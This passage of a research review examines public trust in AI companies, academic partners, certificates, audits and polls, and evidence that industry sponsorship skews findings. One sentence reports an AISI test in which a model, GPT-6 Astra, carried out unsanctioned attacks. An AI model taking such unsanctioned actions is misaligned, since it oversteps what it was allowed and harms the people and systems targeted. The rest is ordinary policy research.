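The same five researchers got a different result when they left out the recommendation. In *Public perceptions of federal science advisory boards depend on their composition* (2020), Drummond, Gray and colleagues asked a nationally representative sample of 900 Americans about a board with 80%, 50% or 20% industry scientists. For a person of average political views, changing the board from 80% industry scientists to 80% academics raised trust in its impartiality by 0.44 points on a seven-point scale.

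The effect depended heavily on participants' politics, which they rated on a seven-point scale from conservative to liberal. The researchers' model implies a gain of 0.88 points from the academic majority for someone two points more liberal than average, and almost no change for someone two points more conservative than average. An average result such as the one for Kellogg's may therefore hide a difference between people who care a great deal about a company's involvement and people who hardly care.

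People rated a board split evenly between industry and academia 0.28 points higher for impartiality than the industry-dominated one. This difference was not significant without adjusting for people's values and backgrounds, whereas the gain from an academic majority remained significant. As in the Kellogg's experiments, people gave less credit for an even split than for keeping industry influence small.

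### How far the results apply to AI

Nobody appears to have repeated Besley's design with an AI company. Experiments on AI companies have varied factors such as transparency and compliance with standards, but not the mix of research partners. In ANU Reporter (2024), the Australian researcher Kimin Eom predicts that technology companies' money could make people see AI research as less trustworthy. He recommends that companies, universities and governments fund and manage research together. His prediction fits the results of the food experiments, but those results give little reason to expect that joint management alone would restore trust.

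Besley's participants were Americans who do small paid tasks online, and at least 80% were white in the first two studies. That matters less for comparing randomly assigned groups than for estimating what a whole country thinks. The researchers also excluded anyone who couldn't correctly name the partners. Many people who see a headline about an AI safety test won't notice who carried it out, so a company's name probably does less harm in everyday life, and a university's name less good.

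When a study includes only one organisation of each type, it also can't separate the effect of the sector from the effect of the particular organisation or its name. People may have reacted to Kellogg's itself, or to the word "Concerned" in the name of the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS). An AI company's partner might instead be a little-known non-profit that depends on the industry for access, and there is no reason to think it would help as much as UCS. Similarly, most Americans have heard of the CDC and the FDA, but few are likely to know CAISI, a testing centre that has had three names in about three years. CAISI may struggle to make a project seem fairer if a famous health agency couldn't.

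Opinions about AI could make the company's effect larger or smaller. Kellogg's was well liked among companies of its kind, and a more controversial AI company might do more harm to a project. But people may also have less confidence in the academics to begin with. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) found that Americans viewed AI scientists less favourably than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they thought AI research was having unintended consequences. If people already distrust a university's AI researchers, there is less trust to lose when a company joins their project, and a company gains less credibility by bringing the university into its own.

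Walter and colleagues also found that political ideology predicted people's opinions of AI science much less strongly than their opinions of climate science. The split between liberals and conservatives that Drummond and colleagues found may therefore be weaker for AI partnerships.

The biggest difference is probably the company's role. Scientists can study trans fats without Kellogg's, so involving it looks like a suspicious choice, but they need an AI company's cooperation to study its unreleased models. Readers who understand this may forgive the company's involvement more easily, especially if the alternative is for the company to test the model alone. But they may also realise that the company can decide what its partners see, and the survey by Barrios and colleagues suggests that this sort of control worries people more than money does.

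## Experiments on standards, audits and certificates for AI

Most experiments on AI companies tell people that a company follows a certain standard, has passed an audit or holds a certificate, rather than naming a research partner. A certificate is a statement by an organization that a product meets a standard. Several experiments also vary how well the AI works, so they show how much an outsider's approval matters compared with the quality of the product.

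### Standards and openness

In *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025) asked 600 people in Singapore to rate fictional AI companies. The descriptions covered five features with three possible versions each, giving 243 possible companies. Each person rated 40 of them. The researchers treated the first 13 ratings as practice, leaving 27 per person and 16,200 in all.

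| What participants read about the company | Compared with | Points added |
|---|---|---|
| It fully explains how its AI works | No explanation | 1.82 |
| It explains selectively how its AI works | No explanation | 0.87 |
| It envisions benefits for society and uses customers' feedback | It does neither | 1.52 |
| It envisions benefits for society but ignores feedback | It does neither | 0.69 |
| It follows international industry standards | Its own internal standards | 0.62 |
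| It follows national industry standards | Its own internal standards | 0.47 |
| It trains its AI on a large amount of public data | A small amount of public data | 0.43 |
| Its AI copes with a variety of complex environments | Only standard environments | 0.14 |

The researchers' model predicts a rating of about 2.9 for a company with the worst version of every feature and about 7.4 for one with the best. International standards account for roughly a seventh of that difference. People cared more about whether the standards came from outside the company than about whether they were national or international. The descriptions didn't mention anyone checking that the company followed the standards.

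Openness mattered about three times as much as standards. But the descriptions didn't suggest that an ordinary person could understand the company's explanations, so Prissé and colleagues infer that explaining the technology in public gives people confidence by itself. If so, a company could gain trust by publishing a long technical document that very few people read.

The paper concludes that "institutional collaboration" will help build public confidence in AI companies. This goes beyond what the experiment tested, because none of the descriptions named a partner. The researchers reasoned that governments or international regulators would have to help write outside standards, but participants read only that the company adhered to them. The researchers also left out certificates and government regulation after experts advised them that these didn't yet mean much in practice. Their results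 support the narrower claim that people prefer a company that follows standards set by others.

The participants came from Telegram groups that recruit people for experiments, and two thirds had a tertiary education, so the exact figures may not hold for Singapore as a whole.

### Approval of medical AI

Performance hardly mattered in Singapore, probably because the experiment described it vaguely, as in "a variety of complex environments". It mattered a great deal in two American experiments that described performance in terms a patient could picture.

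In the larger experiment, *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues, 2026), 3,000 adults imagined going to a clinic with a rash, where a booth photographs it and an AI model makes a first diagnosis. Participants chose between two versions of this visit six times. The versions differed at random in how well the AI performed, what data it was trained on, whether a clinician was present, and whether the AI had FDA approval or a certificate from the local hospital or the Mayo Clinic, a famous American medical centre.

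The other experiment was about a smartwatch app that looks for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, showed 340 patients 16 pairs of product labels and asked which device they would trust more and which they would be more likely to use. The table shows how much each feature changed the chance that people picked a visit or device, in percentage points.

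| Feature | Choosing the visit (Bracic and colleagues) | Trusting the device (Zhu and colleagues) | Using the device (Zhu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator's approval | 11.1 | 19.3 | 13.3 |
| Mayo Clinic certificate | 11.1 | not tested | not tested |
| Local hospital certificate | 7.8 | not tested | not tested |
| Endorsement by medical experts | not tested | 7.3 | 9.0 |
| Clinician present, or checking the result | 18.4 | 15.5 | 17.9 |
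| Best performance instead of worst | 32.5 | 16.6 | 14.9 |

When people choose between two visits, the average visit is chosen half the time. A difference of 11.1 points therefore means that people chose an approved AI about 55.5% of the time and an unapproved one about 44.5%, so they chose the approved one about 25% more often. Bracic and colleagues word this result as "11% more likely", which can make the difference in points look like a relative increase of 11%.

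The Mayo Clinic's certificate had exactly the same effect as the federal regulator's approval. It represented a proposed network of national laboratories, run by academic medical centres or similar bodies, that would test medical AI, so it is the closest thing in these experiments to a university's backing. But the researchers chose the Mayo Clinic because it is well respected, and a certificate from a new, unknown laboratory would probably help a product less.

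The figures are also averages over all the other features, so they don't show how much a Mayo certificate adds when an AI already has FDA approval. Besley's team found that a second safeguard added little to the first.

FDA approval clearly helped here, whereas in Besley's grain study the FDA's involvement as a research partner did not change how fair people thought the project was. The comparison is loose because the two experiments asked different questions about different products, but the signalling account would predict this result. People know that the FDA can refuse to approve a device, but they don't know which research projects it has turned down. An AI company that announces testing by CAISI or AISI sends the weaker kind of signal, because neither institute approves models.

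Mentioning the regulator's approval raised the chance of choosing to use the device by 19.9 percentage points among patients who were good at reading health information, but by only 5.8 points among those who were less good at it. Approval therefore had less influence on the patients who were less able to judge the device for themselves. Zhu and colleagues recruited volunteers from a health research registry, and more than three quarters had a university degree, so approval might count for less among patients in general.

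### Who issues the certificate

People seem to give a company more credit for an outside audit than for auditing itself. A 2026 survey experiment with 3,002 people found that firms benefited from audits of their AI, and more from external audits than from self-audits. Only a short conference abstract appears to be public, and it gives no figures for these effects.

An earlier British experiment found no such advantage for commercial auditors. In *A consumer perspective of AI certification*, Blösser and Weihrauch (2023) asked 404 people to rate, from 1 to 7, how much they would approve of a body certifying AI for eight uses in health, safety, finance and social services. Each person rated only one kind of certifier. All participants read that the certifier would apply the same international principles, so any differences came from what people thought of the certifier.

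| Certifier | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Government | 4.79 |
| Non-governmental organisation | 4.47 |
| Commercial third party | 4.19 |
| The company itself, declaring that it meets an industry standard | 4.17 |

The government scored significantly higher than the two lowest scorers, but not significantly higher than the non-governmental organisation. Its lead came from health and safety, where the British government already does much of the regulating. In finance and social services, people had no clear preference. The researchers had chosen Britain as a hard test because trust in government there was low by European standards. They didn't include universities.

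Surprisingly, a paid outside auditor did no better than the company's own declaration (bottom of the table). Blösser and Weihrauch suggest that participants may not have understood the difference, or may have imagined that the company had an internal ethics board to check its declaration.

The method may also explain why the two experiments disagree. In a pilot study, where everyone rated all the certifiers, the gaps between their ratings were wider. People who see an outside audit and a self-audit side by side notice that one is more independent, but someone buying a product usually sees only one certificate. The narrower gaps may therefore be closer to how buyers respond. If so, the companies that signed the White House accord and promised to hire outside auditors may get little public credit for it.

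Studies of certification labels, the marks that buyers see on a product, give mixed results too. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed a representative sample of 302 people in Switzerland. Labels increased people's trust in AI and their willingness to use it, whether the stakes were low or high. They eased worries about privacy and data protection more than worries about how well the AI would perform. A safety certificate for a frontier model would mostly have to address worries about performance.

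But *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally made no difference to people's trust in an AI system. Trust rose only among people who already trusted the institution behind the seal. If certificates depend on existing trust in the issuer, one from a little-known body such as CAISI would do little to raise trust in an AI system.

Participants also wanted verification of the AI system more than anything else a seal could stand for, but they understood verification seals the least. A company could exploit this by labeling a product "verified" after a very limited check.

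Professionals have similar doubts. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues, 2025) showed 16 people, most of them with technical experience of AI, a label modelled on the European energy label for household appliances. One participant compared reading it to shopping for a washing machine and called it consumer-friendly, "if what it says is true". The credibility of the labelling authority was one of the main influences on participants' trust, though they disagreed about whether it had to be independent of the company.

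Fischer and colleagues mention a possible reason why only some label experiments find an effect. Labels may work best for systems that people already find moderately trustworthy, and do little for those they trust completely or not at all. If so, a certificate would most help an AI company with a middling reputation.

### Who should write the rules

Certificates and audits depend on rules, and people could reasonably care whether a government or the industry wrote them. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, tested this in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US. Participants chose between pairs of proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. Each proposal aimed either to protect people's safety or to promote innovation, came from either government authorities or technology firms, and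 applied either nationally or internationally.

A proposal's aim affected choices most. Proposals to protect safety led proposals to promote innovation by 12 percentage points, with roughly 56% of choices to 44%. Proposals from governments led those from firms by only about 3 points.

The small lead for governments came from China, Germany, the UK and the US. Brazilians slightly preferred rules written by technology firms, and Indians and South Africans had no significant preference. People also had no clear preference about who should write the rules for AI at work, though they favoured governments for policing and war. Highly educated, high-income people in professional or managerial jobs favoured governments more strongly than others did.

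Lundgren and Tallberg present this as support for public oversight over self-regulation, which is a fair summary of the average. But a lead of 3 points suggests that many people would accept rules written by companies if the rules were plainly meant to protect them. That could help a partnership that includes a company, provided people believe its real purpose is safety. Participants in the experiment didn't have to judge this, because each proposal stated its purpose as a fact. If an actual company said it puts safety first, people would view the claim with the suspicion they showed towards Kellogg's.

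The experiment also offered rules from the government or from firms, but not rules the two had written together, so it is unclear whether participants would see such a partnership as a sensible compromise or as the industry getting its way.

### The auditor or the findings

American research on election audits, in which officials or contractors recount a sample of the ballots, suggests that people pay more attention to how an audit was done than to what it found, though the findings ought to matter more. *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?*, a working draft by Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues (2023), reports several experiments with 2,000 Americans.

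In the first experiment, everyone read that a Democrat had won a presidential election. Some read nothing more, and some also read that an audit had confirmed the result. A third group learned that the audited count differed from the original by 0.02% of the vote, and a fourth learned that it differed by 1%.

Hearing about an election audit without a specific error figure had no detectable effect. Hearing a figure made people slightly more confident that the right candidate had won. The gain was about the same for an error of 0.02% (0.060 on the researchers' measure) as for an error of 1% (0.055). Perhaps an exact number made the audit seem more thorough. Neither figure made people significantly more confident that the election was secure or that votes were counted as voters intended.

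The researchers then ran a conjoint experiment in which people chose which of two counties had the more reliable result. The audits differed in the share of ballots checked, the number of errors found (0, 10 or 100), who did the work and what happened to the results. Publication had the largest effect, as counties that posted their audit results publicly gained the most confidence and counties that withheld them lost the most. Checking 10% of ballots inspired more confidence than checking 1%, and an outside contractor inspired more than state or local officials did. The number of errors had no consistent effect.

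Jaffe and colleagues consider this reaction sensible. Every audit in these experiments left the winner unchanged, and a few miscounted votes don't matter if the right person won. They add that this reasoning holds only if the errors aren't exceptionally large.

That defence doesn't apply to AI. An election audit has a simple verdict that small errors don't change, but the main result of an AI model test is often the error rate itself. In AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra, for example, the main finding was how often the model carried out unsanctioned attacks, and anyone who noticed only who had run the test would have missed it. But few readers know what rate would be acceptable, so many may rely on the tester's name instead.

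The result on publication is more encouraging, because publishing can also make an audit more reliable. If people react to AI tests in the same way, publishing its reports on American models would be the step most likely to make CAISI's work credible, but CAISI keeps them private.

Opinions of an auditor can also split along party lines. Republicans and independents strongly preferred outside contractors, while Democrats trusted them less. Jaffe and colleagues trace this split to the aftermath of the 2020 election, when Republican politicians in Arizona and Wisconsin hired outsiders to re-examine the vote. Two disputed audits seem to have been enough to change how millions of people saw outside auditors. AI auditing is young, and its first public dispute could similarly change how people see AI auditors.

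### Labels that raise trust whatever they certify

In nearly all these experiments, the researchers invented the product, so no participant could be wrong to trust it. In real life, a certificate that makes sound products more popular will also make unsound products more popular if they carry it.

Suppose 1,000 people are offered an AI system for medical advice and 400 would use it without a certificate. A certificate that raises this share by 11 percentage points adds 110 users. They get good advice if the system is sound, but otherwise the certificate has exposed them to bad advice, and they may be less careful than the first 400 because they believe somebody has checked the system.

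Whether such a label does more good than harm depends on how many of the products that carry it deserve it. Let *p* be the share of labelled products that are sound, *B* the average benefit to each extra user of a sound product, and *H* the average harm to each extra user of an unsound one. If the label attracts the same number of extra users to each product, it does more good than harm only when

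*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*

If the harm is four times the benefit, *p* must be above 0.8. A certifier would then do more harm than good if only 70% of the products it passed deserved their certificates. Where a failure could be catastrophic, as with a model that helps someone make a weapon, *p* would have to be very close to 1.

Labels of this kind also favor lenient certifiers. If buyers respond equally to a strict certificate and a lenient one, a company has an incentive to choose the lenient one, which is cheaper and easier to get. Strict certifiers then lose customers, and *p* falls. The British result shows how this could begin, since a company there would gain almost no public approval by paying an outside auditor instead of making its own declaration.

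*Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits* notes that outside audits of suppliers' social responsibility are often too lenient, particularly when the auditor feels beholden to the supplier.

Audits of AI ethics may use industry standards, general guidelines or the firm's own AI principles as their criteria (Schiff et al., 2024), so the word "audited" alone doesn't show a buyer how demanding the audit was.

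A label may even discourage people from looking further. In a second experiment, Zhu and colleagues had patients rate one device label at a time. Mentioning the regulator's approval doubled the odds of stronger agreement that the label gave patients all the information they needed, but it did not significantly increase their agreement that the label helped them decide whether to use the device.

People do respond, however, to a label that is easy to read and can show bad news. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, gave 100 people advertisements for invented smart fridges and voice assistants. Some products carried a traffic-light label that graded their trustworthiness as low, middle or high. The higher the grade, the more people trusted the product, the more willing they were to use it and the more money they thought it was worth.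 A low grade made a product less attractive than having no label. An ordinary certificate can't have this effect, because a product that fails doesn't get one.

Grades solve only part of the problem. Participants could not tell whether a grade was accurate, and a lenient certifier can give out high grades as easily as certificates. Companies also have to agree to show low grades. People rated unlabelled products about the same as products with a middle grade, so a company expecting a low grade would do better to stay out of a voluntary scheme and let customers assume its product was average.

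## Surveys of whom people trust to develop and oversee AI

Participants in the food experiments rated research as less fair when a company took part, whoever the other partners were. Opinion poll results are more favourable to partnerships.

### Who should run the most capable systems

The poll closest to the subject comes from RAND, an American non-profit research institute. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports on a nationally representative survey of 2,000 US adults in March and April 2025. Respondents rated out of 10 how important it is that a responsible body, "such as the U.S. government or a non-profit organization", monitor AI systems that rival or exceed human abilities. The rating was 6 or higher for 78% of respondents and 10 for 48%.

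They then had to say whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems. The choices were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, "no oversight necessary" and "none of the above". The largest group chose "none of the above". More than half of the others picked one of the two partnerships.

Sargent and colleagues interpret "none of the above" as having no opinion, since the list had no "don't know" option. But some of these people may have considered the question and trusted nobody on the list, or may not want anyone to run such systems. The list also left out universities and non-profit groups, although the earlier question had mentioned non-profits as a possible overseer. Because so many people chose no institution, supporters of partnerships may be well under half of all respondents.

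The question was about running AI systems, not research on them. Someone might want companies and the government to run a powerful system together, so that neither has full control, and still doubt their joint report that it is safe.

Worry about safety doesn't seem to attract people to public-private partnerships. Sargent and colleagues compared each choice with "none of the above" while holding age, sex, income and views about competition with China constant. Each extra point of importance that people gave to monitoring was associated with 23% higher odds of choosing a multinational partnership, but only 2% higher odds of choosing a public-private one, which was not statistically significant. The public-private option is the one that most resembles a testing agreement between an AI company and its own government. Men's odds of choosing the public-private option were about 2.6 times women's,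 and the odds for households with incomes of at least $100,000 were about 2.9 times those for households with less than $25,000.

Support for multinational partnerships may also be fragile because the same survey didn't mention that a partnership might mean the US giving up some control. Of the people surveyed, 72% rated the importance of the US leading the world in AI at least 6 out of 10. *AI Governance*, a report by the AI governance non-profit Fathom, describes a survey in which people had to choose between international coordination on artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across most tasks) and the US keeping full control of its own path. Coordination led by only 49% to 41%.

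### Who should oversee and test AI

Americans agree much less about who should monitor AI safety than about whether it should be monitored. *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) reports a survey of 1,000 US adults by Just Capital, an organisation that ranks companies on their conduct, on 18 August 2026. The most popular choice of monitor was a federal agency similar to the FDA, with 23%. An industry coalition of AI technology leaders got 18%, an international board of industry experts 13%, and an association of industry leaders overseen by Congress 11%. The remaining respondents included 20% who were not sure.

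Just Capital correctly concludes that there is no consensus, but the list of options also affected the ranking. Three of the bodies consisted of people from the industry, and together they got 42%, so the agency might not have come first if there had been a single industry option. The list did not include universities or independent experts. The respondents were also not a random sample of the population, so small differences between the options mean little.

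People who use AI every day were more willing to leave monitoring to the industry, and 29% of them chose the coalition. But they were also more likely to support pausing or slowing AI development so that each new model could be evaluated more carefully (78%, compared with 72% of all adults).

The often-repeated claim that Americans prefer independent experts to company or government testers comes from a 2025 poll that Gallup ran with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 72% of adults wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety before release, 48% wanted the government to, and 37% wanted each company to.

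These figures add up to 157%, so people could choose more than one tester. Independent experts were the most popular choice at 72%, and 48% chose the government, so at least 20% must have chosen both. Many of the people who chose experts therefore weren't rejecting government testing, and a partnership in which experts and officials both test a model would suit them well.

The word "independent" also makes a proposal easier to agree with. Support would probably have been below 72% if the question had said that the company invited and paid the experts, as often happens with frontier models. In the British experiment on certificates, certification by an outside commercial firm got no more approval than a company's own declaration.

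In the same poll, 54% said the government should write the rules and 53% said companies should write them together, but only 16% thought each company should write its own. People may expect rival companies to restrain one another, or may simply like the idea of a shared standard. Either way, a test many companies have agreed on should be easier to defend in public than one a single company wrote for itself.

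A newer poll found even broader support for outside checks. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 89% of 1,690 adults supported requiring independent review of the most powerful systems before release, and 89% supported making companies publish their safety-test results. Respondents could support both without giving anything up. The poll is good evidence that people don't object to independent review, but much weaker evidence that a review would change what they believe about a model.

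### How trust has changed since 2019

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe carried out an early survey of whom Americans trusted with AI, published in 2019 by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Each respondent rated five organisations or groups chosen at random from a list of 15. About half had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers to develop AI. The share was also about half for the US military, and 44% for technology companies. Asked about managing AI in the public's interest, 41% had confidence in technology companies but only 26% in the federal government.

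In 2021, Zhang and colleagues published a survey of 524 researchers who had presented work at leading machine-learning conferences. The researchers had a lot of trust in scientific and international organisations to shape AI in the public interest, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and little in national militaries. The public shared their distrust of Facebook but trusted the military much more than they did. Involving a defence laboratory might therefore have made an AI project more credible to the public but more suspect to researchers.

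Recent American polls mostly show low or falling trust in AI companies. In an online survey of 51,993 people that YouGov conducted for Anthropic in November and December 2025, only 15% of Americans said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent*. Anthropic has little reason to exaggerate distrust of AI companies, so this result is easier to believe than a flattering one would be. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found that seven of the ten leading AI brands lost trust in the US over the previous year. Google's Gemini gained trust there, and trust in both ChatGPT and Gemini rose in nearly every market the firm tracked.

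Trust in governments to regulate AI varies widely between countries. In a 25-country survey by Pew Research Center (2025), 89% of people in India trusted their own country to regulate AI, compared with 22% in Greece, while Americans were almost evenly divided. A government partner could therefore greatly improve a project's reputation in one country but barely affect it in another.

The 41% in 2019 and the later 15% come from surveys that asked about different things, so the drop doesn't show that confidence in AI companies collapsed. Whether respondents appear to trust the industry or the government more depends heavily on the question. The table includes a Fox News poll of registered voters, which Balara (2026) describes.

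| Poll | Question | Companies | Federal government |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI, 2019 | Do you have confidence in them to manage AI in the public's interest? | 41% | 26% |
| Vigers and Lall, 2025 | Who should test AI systems for safety? | 37% | 48% |
| Balara, 2026 | Who should have a great deal of responsibility for AI? | 54% | 51% |
| Verasight, 2026 | Who should have the final say when they disagree about safety? | 16% | 49% |

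Companies do best on survey questions about managing AI or taking responsibility for it, and worst on questions about settling a dispute over safety. This is fairly sensible, because a voter can think the industry should take responsibility for its products without trusting it to judge whether they are safe.

Recent polls provide little information about trust in universities. They usually list "independent experts" as an option instead, which respondents may take to mean a professor, a private testing firm or someone from a campaign group. Fathom found that people trusted independent experts and non-profits most to make sure AI has proper safeguards, ahead of technology companies, federal agencies and elected officials. This is encouraging for universities only if people consider academics independent, and they may not if an academic's laboratory depends on a company's grant.

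In June 2026, 68% of American adults called themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI, up from 60% a year earlier, but their trust in the technology stayed low and barely changed, according to Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026).

### What researchers think of one another's work

Researchers can judge a study by its methods, but they too judge it partly by where it comes from. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them. The project was about why the field does so little research on human participants, but the interviewees' opinions of universities and companies also came up.

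Three interviewees questioned whether research by companies is rigorous and neutral. One of them, a policy manager at a non-profit, said companies have a business incentive to make their models look extremely robust, and that people believe them because "the AI labs have the best scientists". This manager's organisation pays for student fellowships at universities, which can offer ethics review and more neutrality. The only interviewee who worked in industry also worried about the influence of unregulated commercial organisations on research.

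There is less evidence of doubts about academics. One academic, a student, suspected that the AI safety community has "some prejudice" against academic work because it thinks much of the good research has come from outside traditional universities. The study had only one interviewee from industry, so it can't show how company researchers regard academics. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that industry was underrepresented.

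People use company research even when they distrust it. Bo and colleagues cite earlier work showing that industry papers tend to get more citations than university papers. Researchers may cite a company's paper because only the company could have done the experiment, whatever they think of its motives.

The interviewees' remedy was for universities and companies to plan research together instead of working in parallel, and one argued that companies doing risky research should become "more academic". Bo and colleagues suggest that non-profits act as intermediaries, arranging access to company data while protecting the choice of research questions from commercial influence. They also warn against "human-washing", their term for adding human participants to a study for show, without the careful methods needed for useful results. A badly run partnership could likewise add academics to a company's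 study for show.

### Why partnerships do better in surveys than in experiments

People liked partnerships in the RAND survey, whereas a company's involvement lowered a food project's fairness rating by 0.7 to 0.9 points out of 7. The same opinions can produce both results, because choosing among institutions is a different task from judging a given project.

Suppose a woman rates the fairness of research as 5 out of 7 when a university does it alone, 4 when a university and a company do it together, and 3 when the company does it alone. If a survey offers her only the company or the partnership, she chooses the partnership. Given the same ratings, the company's involvement would seem to lower the project's score by a point in an experiment that compared the partnership with the university alone. The RAND survey had no university option, so people who distrusted both companies and the government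 may have chosen a partnership as the least bad option.

Surveys also tend to ask about kinds of organisation rather than the specific partners a real project would have. People who read "public-private partnership" can imagine whichever companies they like best. In the 2019 survey, Americans had more confidence in "tech companies" in general than in any of the big technology companies GovAI named. Facebook did worst, with more than four in ten people reporting no confidence in it.

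Many people also have no opinion when asked about a specific case. When Verasight asked whether companies or the government should have the final say in safety disputes between them, 65% chose one. When it asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge the safety of a particular model, only 44% chose one, favouring the government by about two to one. The other 56% said they didn't know enough about the situation. An actual partnership may therefore meet less enthusiasm than polls with general questions suggest.

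The company's role matters too. A company brings necessary knowledge when it helps to run or oversee AI, but it has a conflict of interest when it helps to study the harms of its own product. So someone can consistently want OpenAI's engineers on an oversight board but not want them to write the board's report on OpenAI.

This explanation fits the results, but the evidence is indirect because the surveys and experiments used different people, products and questions. Experiments are also relatively rare. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 publications on public attitudes to AI and found that nearly 60% relied on surveys and 12.4% on survey experiments. A direct test would ask people which kind of institution should oversee AI, then have the same people rate a safety study by named partners, which would include an AI company for a randomly chosen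 group. If the explanation is right, even people who chose a partnership should rate the study lower when the company is included.

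## Studies of whether industry ties and paid auditors change the findings

People trust research less when a company has paid for it or taken part in it. Whether they are right depends on how much the company's involvement changes the findings. Medicine has the best evidence on this, because companies pay for many trials and researchers usually disclose this in the published reports.

### Company funding in medicine

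Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical research, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* in 2017. The review combines 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. These papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. The table gives risk ratios, which show how many times as common each outcome was in the industry-sponsored studies as in the others.

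| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

If 50 of every 100 independent trials favoured a product, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 of every 100 sponsored trials did. If bias explains the whole difference, about a fifth of the favourable results from sponsored trials would not have been favourable in independent ones. So readers have some reason to discount favourable results from sponsored trials, but not to ignore them. There were too few papers on harms to tell whether sponsorship made a difference there. Cochrane rated the evidence on effectiveness as moderate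 in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low.

The sponsored studies did as well as the others on most of the standard checks for bias, including how they assigned patients to treatments and whether they kept track of them. They did better on blinding, or keeping people from knowing who got which treatment. Cochrane concluded that sponsorship produces a bias that the standard checks don't explain. A reader checking a sponsored paper for bad methods could therefore easily find none.

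Nobody assigned sponsors to these trials at random, so sponsored trials may have gone better because companies pay mainly for trials of drugs they already expect to work. But that wouldn't explain why conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies than in other studies.

*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 industry-sponsored trials. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. The gap was similar between trials with an industry author (91%) and those without one (79%).

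This may be because outside partners make trials more honest, or because companies share the cost of the trials they are least sure about. Either way, the sponsor got the result it wanted four times out of five. Heavily cited trials are also more likely to have succeeded than trials in general.

### How results can tilt without fraud

A sponsor can influence a trial through the question it asks, how it designs and runs the study, how it analyses the data, which results it reports and the "spin" in the conclusions, according to Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017). None of these requires inventing data. Similarly, an AI company could carefully measure how often its chatbot gives dangerous instructions but never ask whether it makes lonely users lonelier.

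In a 2025 paper on industry influence, Bak-Coleman and colleagues give examples of design choices from social media research. In many experiments, researchers ask people to stop using a platform for a few weeks and then look for improvements. Harms such as depression or extremism may build up over years, and a short break is unlikely to undo them, so the researchers will tend to find that the platform does little damage.

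The choice of statistical threshold also matters. Researchers often call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. Meta's researchers used a looser threshold of 10% in one study of benefits to users' well-being. A collaboration on the 2020 US election used a stricter standard and adjusted its figures because it was testing many effects at once. It found that leaving the platform reduced votes for Trump by 2.6%. The adjustment raised the figure for chance from 1.5% to 7.6%, so the effect no longer counted as significant, though it would have under the 10% threshold used in the well-being study. The adjustment is good practice, but a company can make its findings look reassuring by applying a loose standard to benefits and a strict one to harms.

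Unpublished results are harder to detect. Suppose a company runs 20 honest experiments on safeguards that do nothing, and each has a 5% chance of looking like a success by luck. The chance of at least one apparent success is 64%. If the company publishes only that experiment, the paper may be entirely accurate and will still mislead readers. A university that took part only in that experiment could truthfully vouch for it.

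Bak-Coleman and colleagues suspect something like this happened with hate speech on Facebook. The company's employees published a paper showing that hate speech fell after it banned several important accounts, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no paper from the company on a failed attempt. It's hard to believe that Facebook's first attempt worked, though nobody outside the company can be sure without its internal records.

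### Counting ties in technology research

Medical reviewers can compare the results of industry-funded trials with those of other trials because many trials cover similar questions and most trial reports list their funding. Technology research is less uniform, and researchers often don't disclose their industry ties, so most studies of industry influence in that field count ties instead of comparing findings.

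Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, used academics' own websites and CVs to check which computer science research faculty at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto had received grants or awards from any of 14 large technology companies. Of the 149 people whose funding they could establish, 77 (52%) had received such funding, as had 19 of the 33 who had published on AI ethics. When they also counted past jobs and student funding, 32 of the 33 ethics researchers had ties to the companies.

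These numbers are now out of date, and they were uncertain even then. Another 118 academics had published too little about their funding to be classified, so the true share could have been from 29% to 73%. Abdalla and Abdalla compare technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's, but court cases revealed the tobacco companies' motives, and Abdalla and Abdalla say they can't prove that technology companies mean to influence academics. They also did not test whether academics with company money reached different conclusions from those without it.

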